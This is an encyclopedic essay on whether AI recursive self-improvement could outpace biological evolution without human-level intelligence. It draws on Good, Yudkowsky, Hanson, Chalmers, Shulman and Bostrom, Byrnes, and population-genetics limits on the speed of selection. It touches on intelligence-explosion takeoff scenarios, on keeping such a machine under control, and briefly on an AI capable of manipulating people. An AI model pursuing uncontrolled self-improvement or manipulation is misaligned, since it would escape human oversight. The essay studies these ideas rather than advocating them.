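# Evolution as a comparison for AI self-improvement: can a closed loop outpace biological search without human-level intelligence?

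## The argument from evolution and its terms

The argument from evolution is about how quickly artificial intelligence could improve itself. Natural selection, which has no mind, produced human minds. Some writers infer from this that an AI working to improve AI would not have to be as intelligent as a person before its progress became self-sustaining, and that this progress could then be much faster than evolution. The argument is part of a wider debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The debate is mainly about how long takeoff will last.

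### Search, self-improvement and closed loops

Natural selection works on populations whose members differ in ways they pass on to their offspring. Copying errors (mutations) and, in sexual species, the shuffling of two parents' genes keep supplying new variants. If the climate cools, animals with genes for slightly thicker fur leave a few more surviving young than their neighbours, and over many generations the variant can spread until every member of the population carries it, a state biologists call fixation. The next useful mutation arises in animals that already have thick fur. Over long enough periods, such small steps add up to organs as intricate as the eye.

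Computer scientists call a procedure that tries out designs and keeps the better ones a search, even if nothing directs it. Natural selection is a search through the set of possible genomes. Nearly all of them would produce nothing that lives, yet selection keeps finding some of the rare ones that work well. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) lists the working parts of this search as point mutation, random recombination and statistical selection, and says it has no foresight and no model of the world.

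Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then contributes more to the next improvement. The contribution can be small at first. For example, a program might speed up the training of its successor while people do everything else. The term covers an AI that writes a new and better system as well as one that edits its own code. In a closed loop, the products of one round carry out the next round, with little or no human work in between. Horse breeding is an improvement process that is not closed, because faster horses don't make the breeder better at breeding. In his blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared closing the loop to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds.

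In this debate, "human-level" can mean either an overall level of ability or a match with a capable person on every skill, which is a much stricter test. Takeoff starts at roughly human ability, so a loop that started below that level would already be running when takeoff began. Whether a loop can start early is therefore a separate question from how long takeoff lasts.

### From Good's machine to a mindless designer

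The founding argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often cited as 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and Good thought the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The writer Vernor Vinge kept this proviso when he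 quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

Good starts with a machine that already surpasses every human at every intellectual task. His first step is therefore easy to grant, because designing computers is one of those tasks and the machine would by definition do it better than human engineers. But the argument covers only such a machine, and leaves open what a weaker one could set off.

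In a draft of the chapter published in 2008 as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) asked readers to picture a map of possible minds, with all of humanity in one tiny circle. The map lies within a larger space of "optimization processes", meaning anything that reliably hits small targets among a vast number of possibilities. Natural selection belongs in this larger space but outside the region of minds, yet it produces complex machinery.

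The 2013 report applied this to Good's condition, which Yudkowsky wrote seems "sufficient, but far more than necessary". Natural selection produced animals that can write computer science papers, though it cannot write one itself. An AI might fall between natural selection and a human computer scientist. Its individual improvements would be less intelligent than the scientist's, but it could make many more of them, and it would search the space of designs more efficiently than evolution did. Yudkowsky guessed that a self-sustaining loop would start well short of ultraintelligence.

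By then Yudkowsky had been arguing about this for years with the economist Robin Hanson. They debated at length on a blog in late 2008 and again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchanges. ("Foom" is the participants' nickname for very fast self-improvement.) Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools. It keeps its main gains to itself and plans to continue this "closed self-improvement process" until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He granted that tools do improve one another in bursts, but said that these bursts usually end quickly and that, by his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

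Hanson also cited a historical case. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart led a team that developed the computer mouse and a working hypertext system, in the explicit hope that better tools would help the team make better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights besides the few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should fare differently. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depends on how fast a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work or a change in its own structure. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart's team had not.

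In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom examine a related argument, that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do the same in the not-too-distant future. They object that observers will always find intelligent life on their own planet, however hard it is for such life to evolve, and then look for ways to rescue the argument. The argument about loops also starts from the premise that blind evolution produced human intelligence, but it concerns what an AI less able than human engineers can build, rather than what the engineers themselves can build.

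The debate has since moved closer to actual AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that AI can accelerate research, a far weaker condition than Good's, and suggests that such AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

### The argument in numbered steps

Yudkowsky made the case piecemeal, over several texts. Put in order, it runs as follows:

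1. A process without a mind produced human intelligence.
2. That process was slow and wasteful.
3. Its last step, from an ape-like ancestor to humans, was short by its own standards.
4. An AI loop can feed its gains back into the search, which evolution hardly did.
5. So such a loop could outpace evolution without first being as intelligent as a human.

According to premise (1), a process can produce intelligence without possessing it. If a designer had to be at least as intelligent as what it designs, natural selection could not account for human beings.

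Premise (2) sets the standard the loop has to beat. The view is common. *Evolution is dumb and slow, right* opens with the author's friends in technical AI safety calling evolution a dumb and slow algorithm, though the essay goes on to qualify that view. The essay estimates that selection took about four billion years to produce humans.

Premise (3) is meant to address the worry that each gain in intelligence may be harder to achieve than the last, so that a weak improver gets stuck early. The short interval between the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees and modern humans is supposed to count against this. Some authors also read it as a sign of a threshold effect, in which a small change in the brain greatly changed what its owner could do. Yudkowsky was cautious about this second idea in *Hard Takeoff*, writing that the gap "lightly suggests" a critical threshold and adding that several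 million years is enough time for a good deal of complex adaptation.

Premise (4) contrasts what a search finds with how the search works. Natural selection produced *Homo erectus*, an early human species, but the intelligence of *Homo erectus* did not help choose the next mutations. The word "hardly" allows for a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which arose through selection and then changed how selection operates by bringing genes together in new combinations. This kind of feedback would be routine in an AI loop, and Yudkowsky expected each improvement to feed directly into the search for the next.

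The word "outpace" in the conclusion covers a wide range of speeds. Evolution took billions of years, so a loop could beat it and still take millions, which would be of no practical interest to anyone alive. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two observers who have watched life on Earth but never seen an intelligence discuss what the newly arrived humans might do. Both think brains will outpace evolution, but they disagree about how quickly. The Skeptic supposes that brains may be something like 50 per cent faster than natural selection, in which case they will take the lead after another eight billion years. The Believer has in mind a factor of a thousand. In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that the dialogue is a surface analogy and proves nothing. He meant it to show how absurd intelligence would have sounded in advance.

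### Three readings of the conclusion

People who say that AI could take off "without human-level intelligence" may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that the loop can start below human level. Yudkowsky set this claim against Good's, and it concerns only the loop's starting point. It would be true of a system that did AI research worse than people do but kept improving itself without their help, even if that system later levelled off below human ability.

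Another claim is that the loop will not pause at human level, because human ability is not a natural stopping point. In Yudkowsky's draft chapter, the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. *Hard Takeoff* raises a question for those who expect returns on improvement effort to fall as brains get better, which is why the returns should give out at or before the human brain rather than far beyond it. The claim could hold even if the loop starts late. Human researchers might have to do nearly all the work until AI equals them, and the AI might then far surpass them within months.

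The remaining claim is that the AI never matches the human mix of skills. AI systems are superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others, so there may never be a time when one of them is human-level at everything. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that is very good at computer science but not yet at charismatic manipulation of people. If "human-level" means a match on every skill, such a system need not reach human level before it improves itself. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the system might still have to equal or surpass the best human researchers at the one skill it uses to improve itself.

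The four premises support the three claims unequally. Premises (1), (2) and (4) bear on the early start. Only premise (3) addresses the range of ability just below the human level, and none addresses the mix of skills.

### Outer and inner process

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes an inner algorithm from an outer one, which helps keep the premises separate. His example is a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. The inner algorithm plays the game, taking in the pixels on the screen and putting out moves. The outer algorithm is a learning procedure that edits the inner one so that it tends to play better over time. In the evolution of the brain, the brain's own processing was the inner algorithm and natural selection was the outer one.

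Anson Ho adopted this division in a 2021 survey of evolutionary analogies in the takeoff debate. He added a third level, effects, which covers what one can observe about the resulting intelligence regardless of the mechanism behind it. The survey lists seven analogies and seven disanalogies between evolution and AI, and assigns each to one or more levels. For AI, what counts as outer or inner can vary. In the Pac-Man example, the outer algorithm is the training procedure, probably gradient descent, which adjusts a network's settings a little at a time. Ho's outer algorithm is the human search for better AI designs, and gradient descent is his example of an inner one. Taken broadly, the outer process is whatever builds the mind, including both training and research, and the inner process is the learning and thinking that the mind then does.

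Premises (1) and (2) are about how little understanding the outer process needed and how much time and waste it involved. Premise (3) is the observation that two kinds of animal differ greatly in what they can do after a short separation. That difference is an effect, and its cause might lie in the inner process, if human brains work better, or in the outer process, if selection began to favour intelligence more strongly.

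Premise (4) concerns the connection between the two processes. Ho lists recursive improvement among the disanalogies. The argument is odd in this respect, because its first three premises draw lessons from evolution while the fourth depends on AI being unlike evolution. The conclusion also mixes the levels, since it compares the speed of two outer processes but sets a condition on the intelligence of the AI that does the improving.

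In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related but different argument that uses the same terms. According to that argument, evolution built human learning, which is much faster than evolution itself, and AI training, the outer process, will likewise create an inner process in the AI that gains abilities faster than training can add them. In a closed loop, by contrast, the inner process takes over the work of the outer one, so a gain in the AI's ability also improves the search for its successor.

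## What a mindless process shows about the intelligence a designer needs

Biologists accept that a process without a mind produced human intelligence, and the argument from evolution relies on what this implies about designers in general. Before Darwin proposed such a process, the theologian William Paley argued that living things imply a creator, just as a watch implies a watchmaker. *Teleonomy*, an article on purpose in biology, recounts that Paley thought an intelligent creator was necessary because no other cause could make living things look so well designed.

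### How an organ forms without a plan

An eye can evolve without foresight because each small change improves sight immediately. A flat patch of light-sensitive cells lets an animal tell light from dark. If some of its descendants have the patch in a shallow dent, the rim shades part of it, and these animals can tell roughly where the light comes from. A deeper pit with a narrower opening gives a better sense of direction and eventually a dim image. Clear tissue across the opening can bend the light and sharpen the image. At each stage, the animals that see slightly better leave slightly more young, which inherit the change.

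The parts of a modern eye depend on one another. A lens, for example, is no use without light-sensitive cells behind it. Yudkowsky describes how small steps can produce this dependence. Suppose a gene variant A is useful by itself and spreads through the population. A variant B that helps only animals with A is then an advantage and spreads too, followed by a variant C that needs both. Then a new version of A appears that works better but depends on B and C. The system now fails if any of the three is removed, although every change was an improvement when it arose.

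*What if Eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025) recreated part of this process on a computer. Its simulated animals start with a single light-sensing cell, and their eyes and behaviour then evolve together. According to MIT's page on the project, animals that had to navigate evolved compound eyes, like those of insects, while animals that had to tell objects apart evolved eyes more like cameras.

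The same process produced people, so a designer need not be as intelligent as what it designs, as premise (1) states. This also refutes the claim that nobody can build an intelligent thing without first understanding intelligence. One of Darwin's critics, R. B. MacKenzie, complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) accepts this as a fair summary of the theory and sees nothing wrong with it. He compares it with a discovery of Alan Turing's. Before Turing, "computers" were people, many with mathematics degrees. He showed that a machine could do their calculations without knowing what arithmetic is, by following rules that depend only on its current state and the symbol in front of it.

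Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the argument most briefly in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On a page titled *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, they reply to readers who doubt that people can build what they do not understand. They argue that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it, and that AI developers have come a long way with gradient descent, which does not require such understanding either. They allow that understanding might still help in practice.

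A single counterexample refutes a claim that something is necessary. *Natural Induction*, an article on other possible sources of adaptation, notes that Darwin showed at least one natural process can produce adaptive organisation without a designer. But not every mindless process can do this. Wind and rain have shaped mountains for billions of years without producing anything that thinks. They lack the variation, inheritance and selection that make evolution a search. An AI less able than a human engineer would also need these, or substitutes for them.

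### From evolved minds to built ones

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used the evolution of intelligence to argue that people can create it as well:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Defeaters are whatever stops people from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He defends the second step by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to do the same much faster.

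Chalmers lists several ways to resist this argument. Evolution might have needed help from a superior intelligence, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Someone who thinks evolution needed a miracle, or luck on that scale, must now reject the first premise, and the second becomes easier to accept. Chalmers still considers the first premise plausible.

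Shulman and Bostrom divide the reasoning into two arguments. The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as evidence about how hard the task is:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
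5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

"Non-hard" here means that small improvements lead from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and that such brains evolve on most planets with life. The argument from evolutionary algorithms has the same first two premises. Its third premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much selection as evolution carried out. If so, a program that breeds and selects other programs could produce human-level intelligence even if nobody knew how to design it. The weak point is the amount of computing required, which Shulman and Bostrom consider far out of reach unless clever shortcuts reduce it enormously.

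The argument from problem difficulty has a different weakness, in its third premise. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary record. And anyone confident that engineers could solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution would not need evolution's example. A loop that starts below human level has no human engineers to rely on, so a conclusion that depends on their ability does not automatically apply to it.

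### Luck and the position of the observer

Both arguments assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Its success on Earth does not settle this, because of the observation selection effect. Even if intelligence arose on only one in a trillion planets with life, the intelligent inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them.

The effect weakens any inference about how readily a mindless process produces minds. With enough planets, even a method that almost always fails will work somewhere, and an AI loop running on the computers of a single planet could not rely on that many attempts. But the effect does not restore the claim that a designer must be intelligent, because even if minds evolved on only one planet in a trillion, a mindless process still produced them there.

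How much evidence remains depends on how observers should reason about their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a story. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman who knows all this discovers she is in one of the first ten rooms and must judge which way the coin fell.

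Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from all the observers in some group, such as all the people God created. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin fell heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it fell tails. She started with even odds, so learning her room number raises the probability of heads to 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, so before she learns her room number she should consider tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning the number then brings her back to even odds.

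Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the argument from evolution holds up very well. Shulman and Bostrom compare a scenario in which intelligence evolves easily with one in which only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ develops human-level intelligence. The first scenario has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so the assumption raises its odds by the same factor. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that. They note that some people will object to settling a factual question this way. The assumption also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, if one initially gives that idea any nonzero probability.

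The Self-Sampling Assumption gives no such boost. If the group consists of evolved intelligent beings, all of them live on planets where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard. Useful evidence must then come from events that were not necessary for observers to exist.

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. An untrained crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. People could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so the selection effect does not explain them. This is evidence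 against the idea that getting from a primitive nervous system to complex learning takes extraordinary luck.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge gaps in the evidence. An octopus's brain may work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level thought, just as a program that plays superb chess may be useless for anything else. The shared ancestor may have had a rare feature that made later progress possible. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. And no other species has reached human level, although that may be because humans occupied the niche first. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from crows and chimpanzees to humans may be the hard part, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain.

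The timing of evolution provides further evidence, but it is mixed. The physicist Brandon Carter saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, humans would probably have appeared early in Earth's history. They appeared late, so Carter inferred that intelligence probably takes much longer than that to evolve and that most planets like Earth never produce it.

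But the same kind of reasoning limits how many lucky steps there can have been. Robin Hanson imagined people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes 0.01 hours on average and the hardest 100 hours, and we hear only about people who open all five. In these runs, the hard locks all take about the same time, roughly 0.2 or 0.3 hours each. This would be true even if one of them took a million years on average, because we never hear about anyone who needed more than the hour. The time left at the end tends to be about as long as the time between opening one hard lock and the next, so if a lot of time remains, there were probably only a few hard locks.

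A hard step is one that would take longer, on average, than a planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. Earth has about 1.1 billion years of habitability left, so roughly four-fifths of its habitable period has passed. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, only about 21 per cent (0.8 to the seventh power) of the planets that evolve it would do so as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that hundreds of hard steps are out of the question, and that at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, they find the evidence mixed, but perhaps moderately in favour of the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve.

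Yudkowsky agrees that the steps most likely to have been hard came early, such as the origin of life or of many-celled organisms. The road from mouse-like ancestors to humans took about 50 million years, which he thinks is probably too short to include a hard step. He adds that a step can be hard for evolution but easy for an engineer. Evolution has produced the freely rotating wheel only a few times, because the intermediate forms rarely help the organism, while people make wheels all the time. Even if evolution gets as far as mice on only one planet in 10⁵⁰, engineers might get that far without difficulty, and they could also take a mouse apart to see how it works.

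This reply is stronger for human engineers than for a loop without them, because a weak AI might share some of evolution's blind spots. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if simple self-improving programs all got stuck at about the same point below the level of a mouse, that point might be evolution's hard step, and the first program to get past it might go a long way. He was not sure he had much confidence in this advice.

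### Tests that nobody had to write

A search needs some way to tell better candidates from worse ones. In a computer search, a scoring rule called a fitness function does this, and Shulman and Bostrom note that it typically takes more computation than any other part. Evolution needed nobody to define or measure good eyesight, because rabbits with slightly better eyes escaped more foxes. In the simulations by Tiwary and colleagues, the researchers had to choose the tasks, and the tasks determined which kind of eye evolved. So the intelligence that the designer lacks may have to come from whoever writes the tests. This objection is especially strong against a loop below human level, because an AI that cannot tell whether its successor is better at research cannot reliably choose which version to keep.

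Predators, cold winters and rivals tested animals without understanding intelligence, so a test can be as mindless as the search that uses it. Nature was also a rather poor test of intelligence. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, and in a very dangerous place an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Much of the selection also acted on traits unrelated to thinking, such as immune defenses against constantly evolving parasites.

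Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of the ancestral one. Some AI programs already develop in very simple worlds, such as games and formal mathematics, where scoring can be automatic. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the world must be physically realistic, as a sceptic might insist. A realistic simulation would require far more resources, and robots evolving in the real world might take millions of years.

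Good tests are easier to find for some abilities than for others. A program can check who won a game or whether a proof is valid. It is much harder to check whether a new training method will make an AI a better researcher, and there is no ready-made test for that in nature.

### Whether developers search or design

Even with good tests, developers may prefer to design an AI rather than search for one. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that people will write the learning algorithm of a human-level AI themselves, much as they write other software. He rejects a scenario in which an outer algorithm does most of the design work by searching for an inner one, so developers cannot tell how the inner one learns, and the inner one then works as a general intelligence without further help from the outer one. He thinks parts of this scenario may come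 true, but not all of them together.

He prefers to compare the human genome with the source code of an AI program. Learning during a person's life then corresponds to training, and an adult's thinking to what the trained system does. Evolution has no counterpart, because engineers write the code instead.

Byrnes supports this partly with history. Engineers who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics and tried things out, rather than evolving designs over many generations. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves. He thinks automated search suits programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few general principles but can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. If every trial takes that long, a search yields enough information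 to adjust some settings, but probably not enough to find a new way of learning.

Byrnes also expects a blindly discovered algorithm to run slowly. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, so it has to sort a list using a method built from multiplications. A programmer who knew the list needed sorting could use ordinary code that runs far faster. He expects the difference to be many orders of magnitude, though one commenter on his post thought it would be well under tenfold for almost any algorithm of interest.

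Other commenters offered counterexamples. In a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues, an evolutionary search found temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions. Byrnes replied that the search had filled in a single formula, containing at most 104 bits of information, inside a large program that people had written. The researchers had also made sure the method was among the options.

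The language model GPT-3 is a harder case for Byrnes. Through gradient descent, it gained the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Byrnes granted that this was learning of a sort, but doubted that a model could keep building up knowledge this way without further changes to its weights. The example partly supports each side. People designed the network and the training procedure, as Byrnes would expect, but they did not design the way of learning that emerged inside the network, or need to understand it.

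Byrnes's objection is a forecast about how people will build AI, and it could be right even though evolution built minds without any understanding. If it is right, a closed loop needs an AI that can do the engineers' job, which includes working out why a method fails and thinking of a better one. Evolution's success is little evidence of how much understanding that job requires. Byrnes also wrote in the comments that human-level AI might instead be only a few more automated searches away, though he doubted it.

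An AI that is less intelligent than a person might still produce something more intelligent than itself, since natural selection did so with no intelligence at all. Chalmers accepts in principle that the path to superintelligence could begin with a system far below human level, as long as it could improve itself or design better systems. But he adds that humans are the clearest case of a system with this capacity, and that it is not obvious that any less intelligent system has it. In a footnote, he says evolution might count as an indirect example, although he has a more direct kind of creation in mind. Even if evolution does count, it wouldn't show how long such a system would take or how much computing it would need.

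## How fast and how costly biological search was

Premise (2) is that evolution was slow and wasteful. An AI loop could outpace it by taking less calendar time, trying fewer designs or using less computation. Calendar time is the easiest to beat, because a human generation lasts about 25 years, while a computer can test a small change to a program in minutes. A search of 1,840 rounds would take 46,000 years at one round per human generation and 77 days at one round an hour. But a search that only ran its rounds faster would still need as many trials as evolution did, and testing a mind can take a lot of computation.

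### How a useful variant spreads

A new mutation begins in a single individual and often disappears by chance, however useful it is. Its carrier may die young, for example, or may not pass on that copy of the gene. Suppose that carriers leave, on average, 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other members of the population. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay from 2007, Yudkowsky gives two standard formulas for what happens next:

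- The variant's chance of reaching fixation is about 2*s*.
- If it gets there, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm.

Both are approximations for small advantages and large populations.

In a population of 10,000, roughly the breeding population of early *Homo sapiens*, a variant with a 1 per cent advantage (*s* = 0.01) has a 2 per cent chance of fixation, so 49 out of 50 such mutations disappear. A successful one takes about 2 ln(10,000)/0.01, or 1,840 generations, to become fixed. At 25 years per generation, that is about 46,000 years. In a population a hundred times as large, it would take only 50 per cent longer.

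The wait for the mutation to occur can be much longer. Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per 100 million DNA bases per generation. At that rate, counting one copy of the gene per individual, an error at a particular base occurs about once every 10,000 generations in a population of 10,000. If only one in 50 of these errors spreads, the average wait for one that does is 500,000 generations, or 12.5 million years. That is about twice the time since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Evolution could still make progress without any particular mutation because many different ones might help an animal, and selection worked with whichever ones occurred.

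Variants that depend on one another, like those behind the parts of an eye, have to spread one after another. If a variant B gives a 5 per cent advantage only alongside a variant A, and one animal in a hundred carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 per cent, so B is unlikely to spread until A is common. The serial depth of an adaptation is the length of its longest chain of variants in which each depends on the one before. It sets a minimum on how long the adaptation takes to evolve. At 46,000 years a link, a chain of about 130 variants could spread in six million years, not counting any time spent waiting for mutations.

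Selection can keep a good variant of one gene while other genes go on changing, and variants that do not depend on one another can spread at the same time. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) criticises a calculation that instead assumed every trial was a fresh attempt to get all the genes right at once. The resulting number of years had more than 34,000 digits.

Sexual reproduction can also bring together variants that are useless separately, so variants don't always have to spread one after another. In *Satisfiability and Evolution*, Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues studied a model in which an organism has *n* genes and gains a small advantage if its combination of variants meets a logical condition. They proved that combinations that meet the condition almost surely take over the population. The population size and number of generations required grow only as a fixed power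 of *n*, rather than exponentially, but they are also larger when those combinations are initially rarer. The result therefore applies to combinations that shuffling existing variants produces reasonably often, and shuffling doesn't shorten the wait for a new mutation.

### The cost of selection

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued that selection cannot replace many genes at once, because each replacement requires deaths. In *Substitution load revisited*, Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) reconstruct his reasoning and the long dispute that followed.

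Haldane counted "selective deaths", the extra deaths among individuals that lack the better variant, plus the offspring they fail to have because they lack it. He added these up over the whole spread of one variant. The total depends mainly on how rare the variant was at the start. It hardly depends on the size of the advantage, since a larger advantage causes more selective deaths per generation but over fewer generations. If one gene copy in 10,000 carries the variant at the start, the total is about 9.2 times the population size in the simplest model, and 18.4 times in a typical case where each individual has two copies of the gene.

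To be cautious, Haldane assumed that the selective deaths needed to spread one variant total 30 times the population size. He also guessed that, over the long run, these deaths could not exceed about a tenth of the population per generation. Each variant would therefore take an average of 300 generations to spread (30 / 0.1). Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six million years ago, or 240,000 human generations, so on Haldane's figures only 800 variants could have spread by selection since then.

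Later work weakened this limit. Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one that carried every useful variant then spreading, but such an individual is unlikely to exist when many variants are spreading at once. Warren Ewens instead used the best individual that a population of a million would probably contain. With Haldane's 10 per cent and a 1 per cent advantage per variant, this reduces the spacing to about 20 generations, which allows 12,000 variants in six million years. Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein dropped the ideal individual and reasoned that selection can remove only the young beyond those needed to replace the population. With the same 10 per cent, they calculated a spacing of 97 generations.

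Matheson and colleagues were the first to check the 10 per cent figure against data on real organisms. They used survival records for 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small plant, grown in eight different conditions. In all eight, far more than 10 per cent of the deaths contributed to adaptation. However, the plants were not growing in natural conditions, and a plant species that makes many seeds can withstand more deaths than an ape species can. They conclude that no general formula can give a speed limit, because much depends on whether selection acts before or after crowding has thinned the population.

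Selection also slows down when useful variants are close together on a chromosome. Two such variants that arise in different individuals compete until recombination puts them on the same chromosome. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated that this interference limits fixation to about one variant per centimorgan every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome whose ends recombination separates about once in a hundred generations. The human genome is roughly 3,500 centimorgans long, so this limit would allow 17 or 18 fixations per generation, about 5,000 times Haldane's rate. This is an upper limit, and useful mutations may not occur often enough to reach it. *Resampling the pool of genotypic possibilities* also reports simulations of sexual populations in which variants spread equally fast however many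 genes were under selection, which contradicts Haldane.

### Information gained per generation

The limit can also be stated in bits, where one bit of information halves the number of possibilities. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits the geneticist Motoo Kimura with observing that Haldane's cost is exactly the information gained by fixing a variant. If a variant starts at one copy in 10,000, its fixation narrows the possibilities by a factor of 10,000, which is 13.3 bits. Using natural logarithms instead of base two gives Haldane's figure of 9.2.

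A simple argument suggests that selection can add only about one bit of information per generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has picked one eighth of them, which provides at most three bits. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at roughly one bit, shared among all the genes under selection in the population. He calculated from this that the meaningful part of human DNA must fit into 25 megabytes. His simulation then failed to match the result, and he added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation. He still thought about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution.

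The physicist David MacKay had proposed a much higher limit in 1999. In his model, each bit of a genome is either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good bits. Sexual reproduction keeps producing offspring whose fitness varies by about the square root of the number of bits in the genome. If the less fit half of the offspring die, average fitness rises by about that much in each generation. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

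Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects this model and defends the limit of about one bit he derived in 1995. His main objection is that the effects of genes do not just add up. One faulty enzyme can stop a whole chain of chemical reactions in a cell, however good the other enzymes are. He gives the example of a new sense organ that requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The organ is far too improbable to appear all at once, so it evolves in ten stages, each of which adds four bits and raises fitness by 2 per cent. At every stage, one animal in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and their descendants take about 130 generations to make up half the population. The organ therefore needs 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden concedes that his 1995 derivation was not a rigorous proof.

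The most general result is in between. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that is higher than the early ones by a factor of *N*, the population size. A population can approach it only if selection on each gene is weak, because much of the cost of strong selection goes into fixing a variant faster rather than making fixation more likely. In theory, a population of 10,000 could gain 600 bits per generation at a modest cost, enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. They consider it unlikely that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed.

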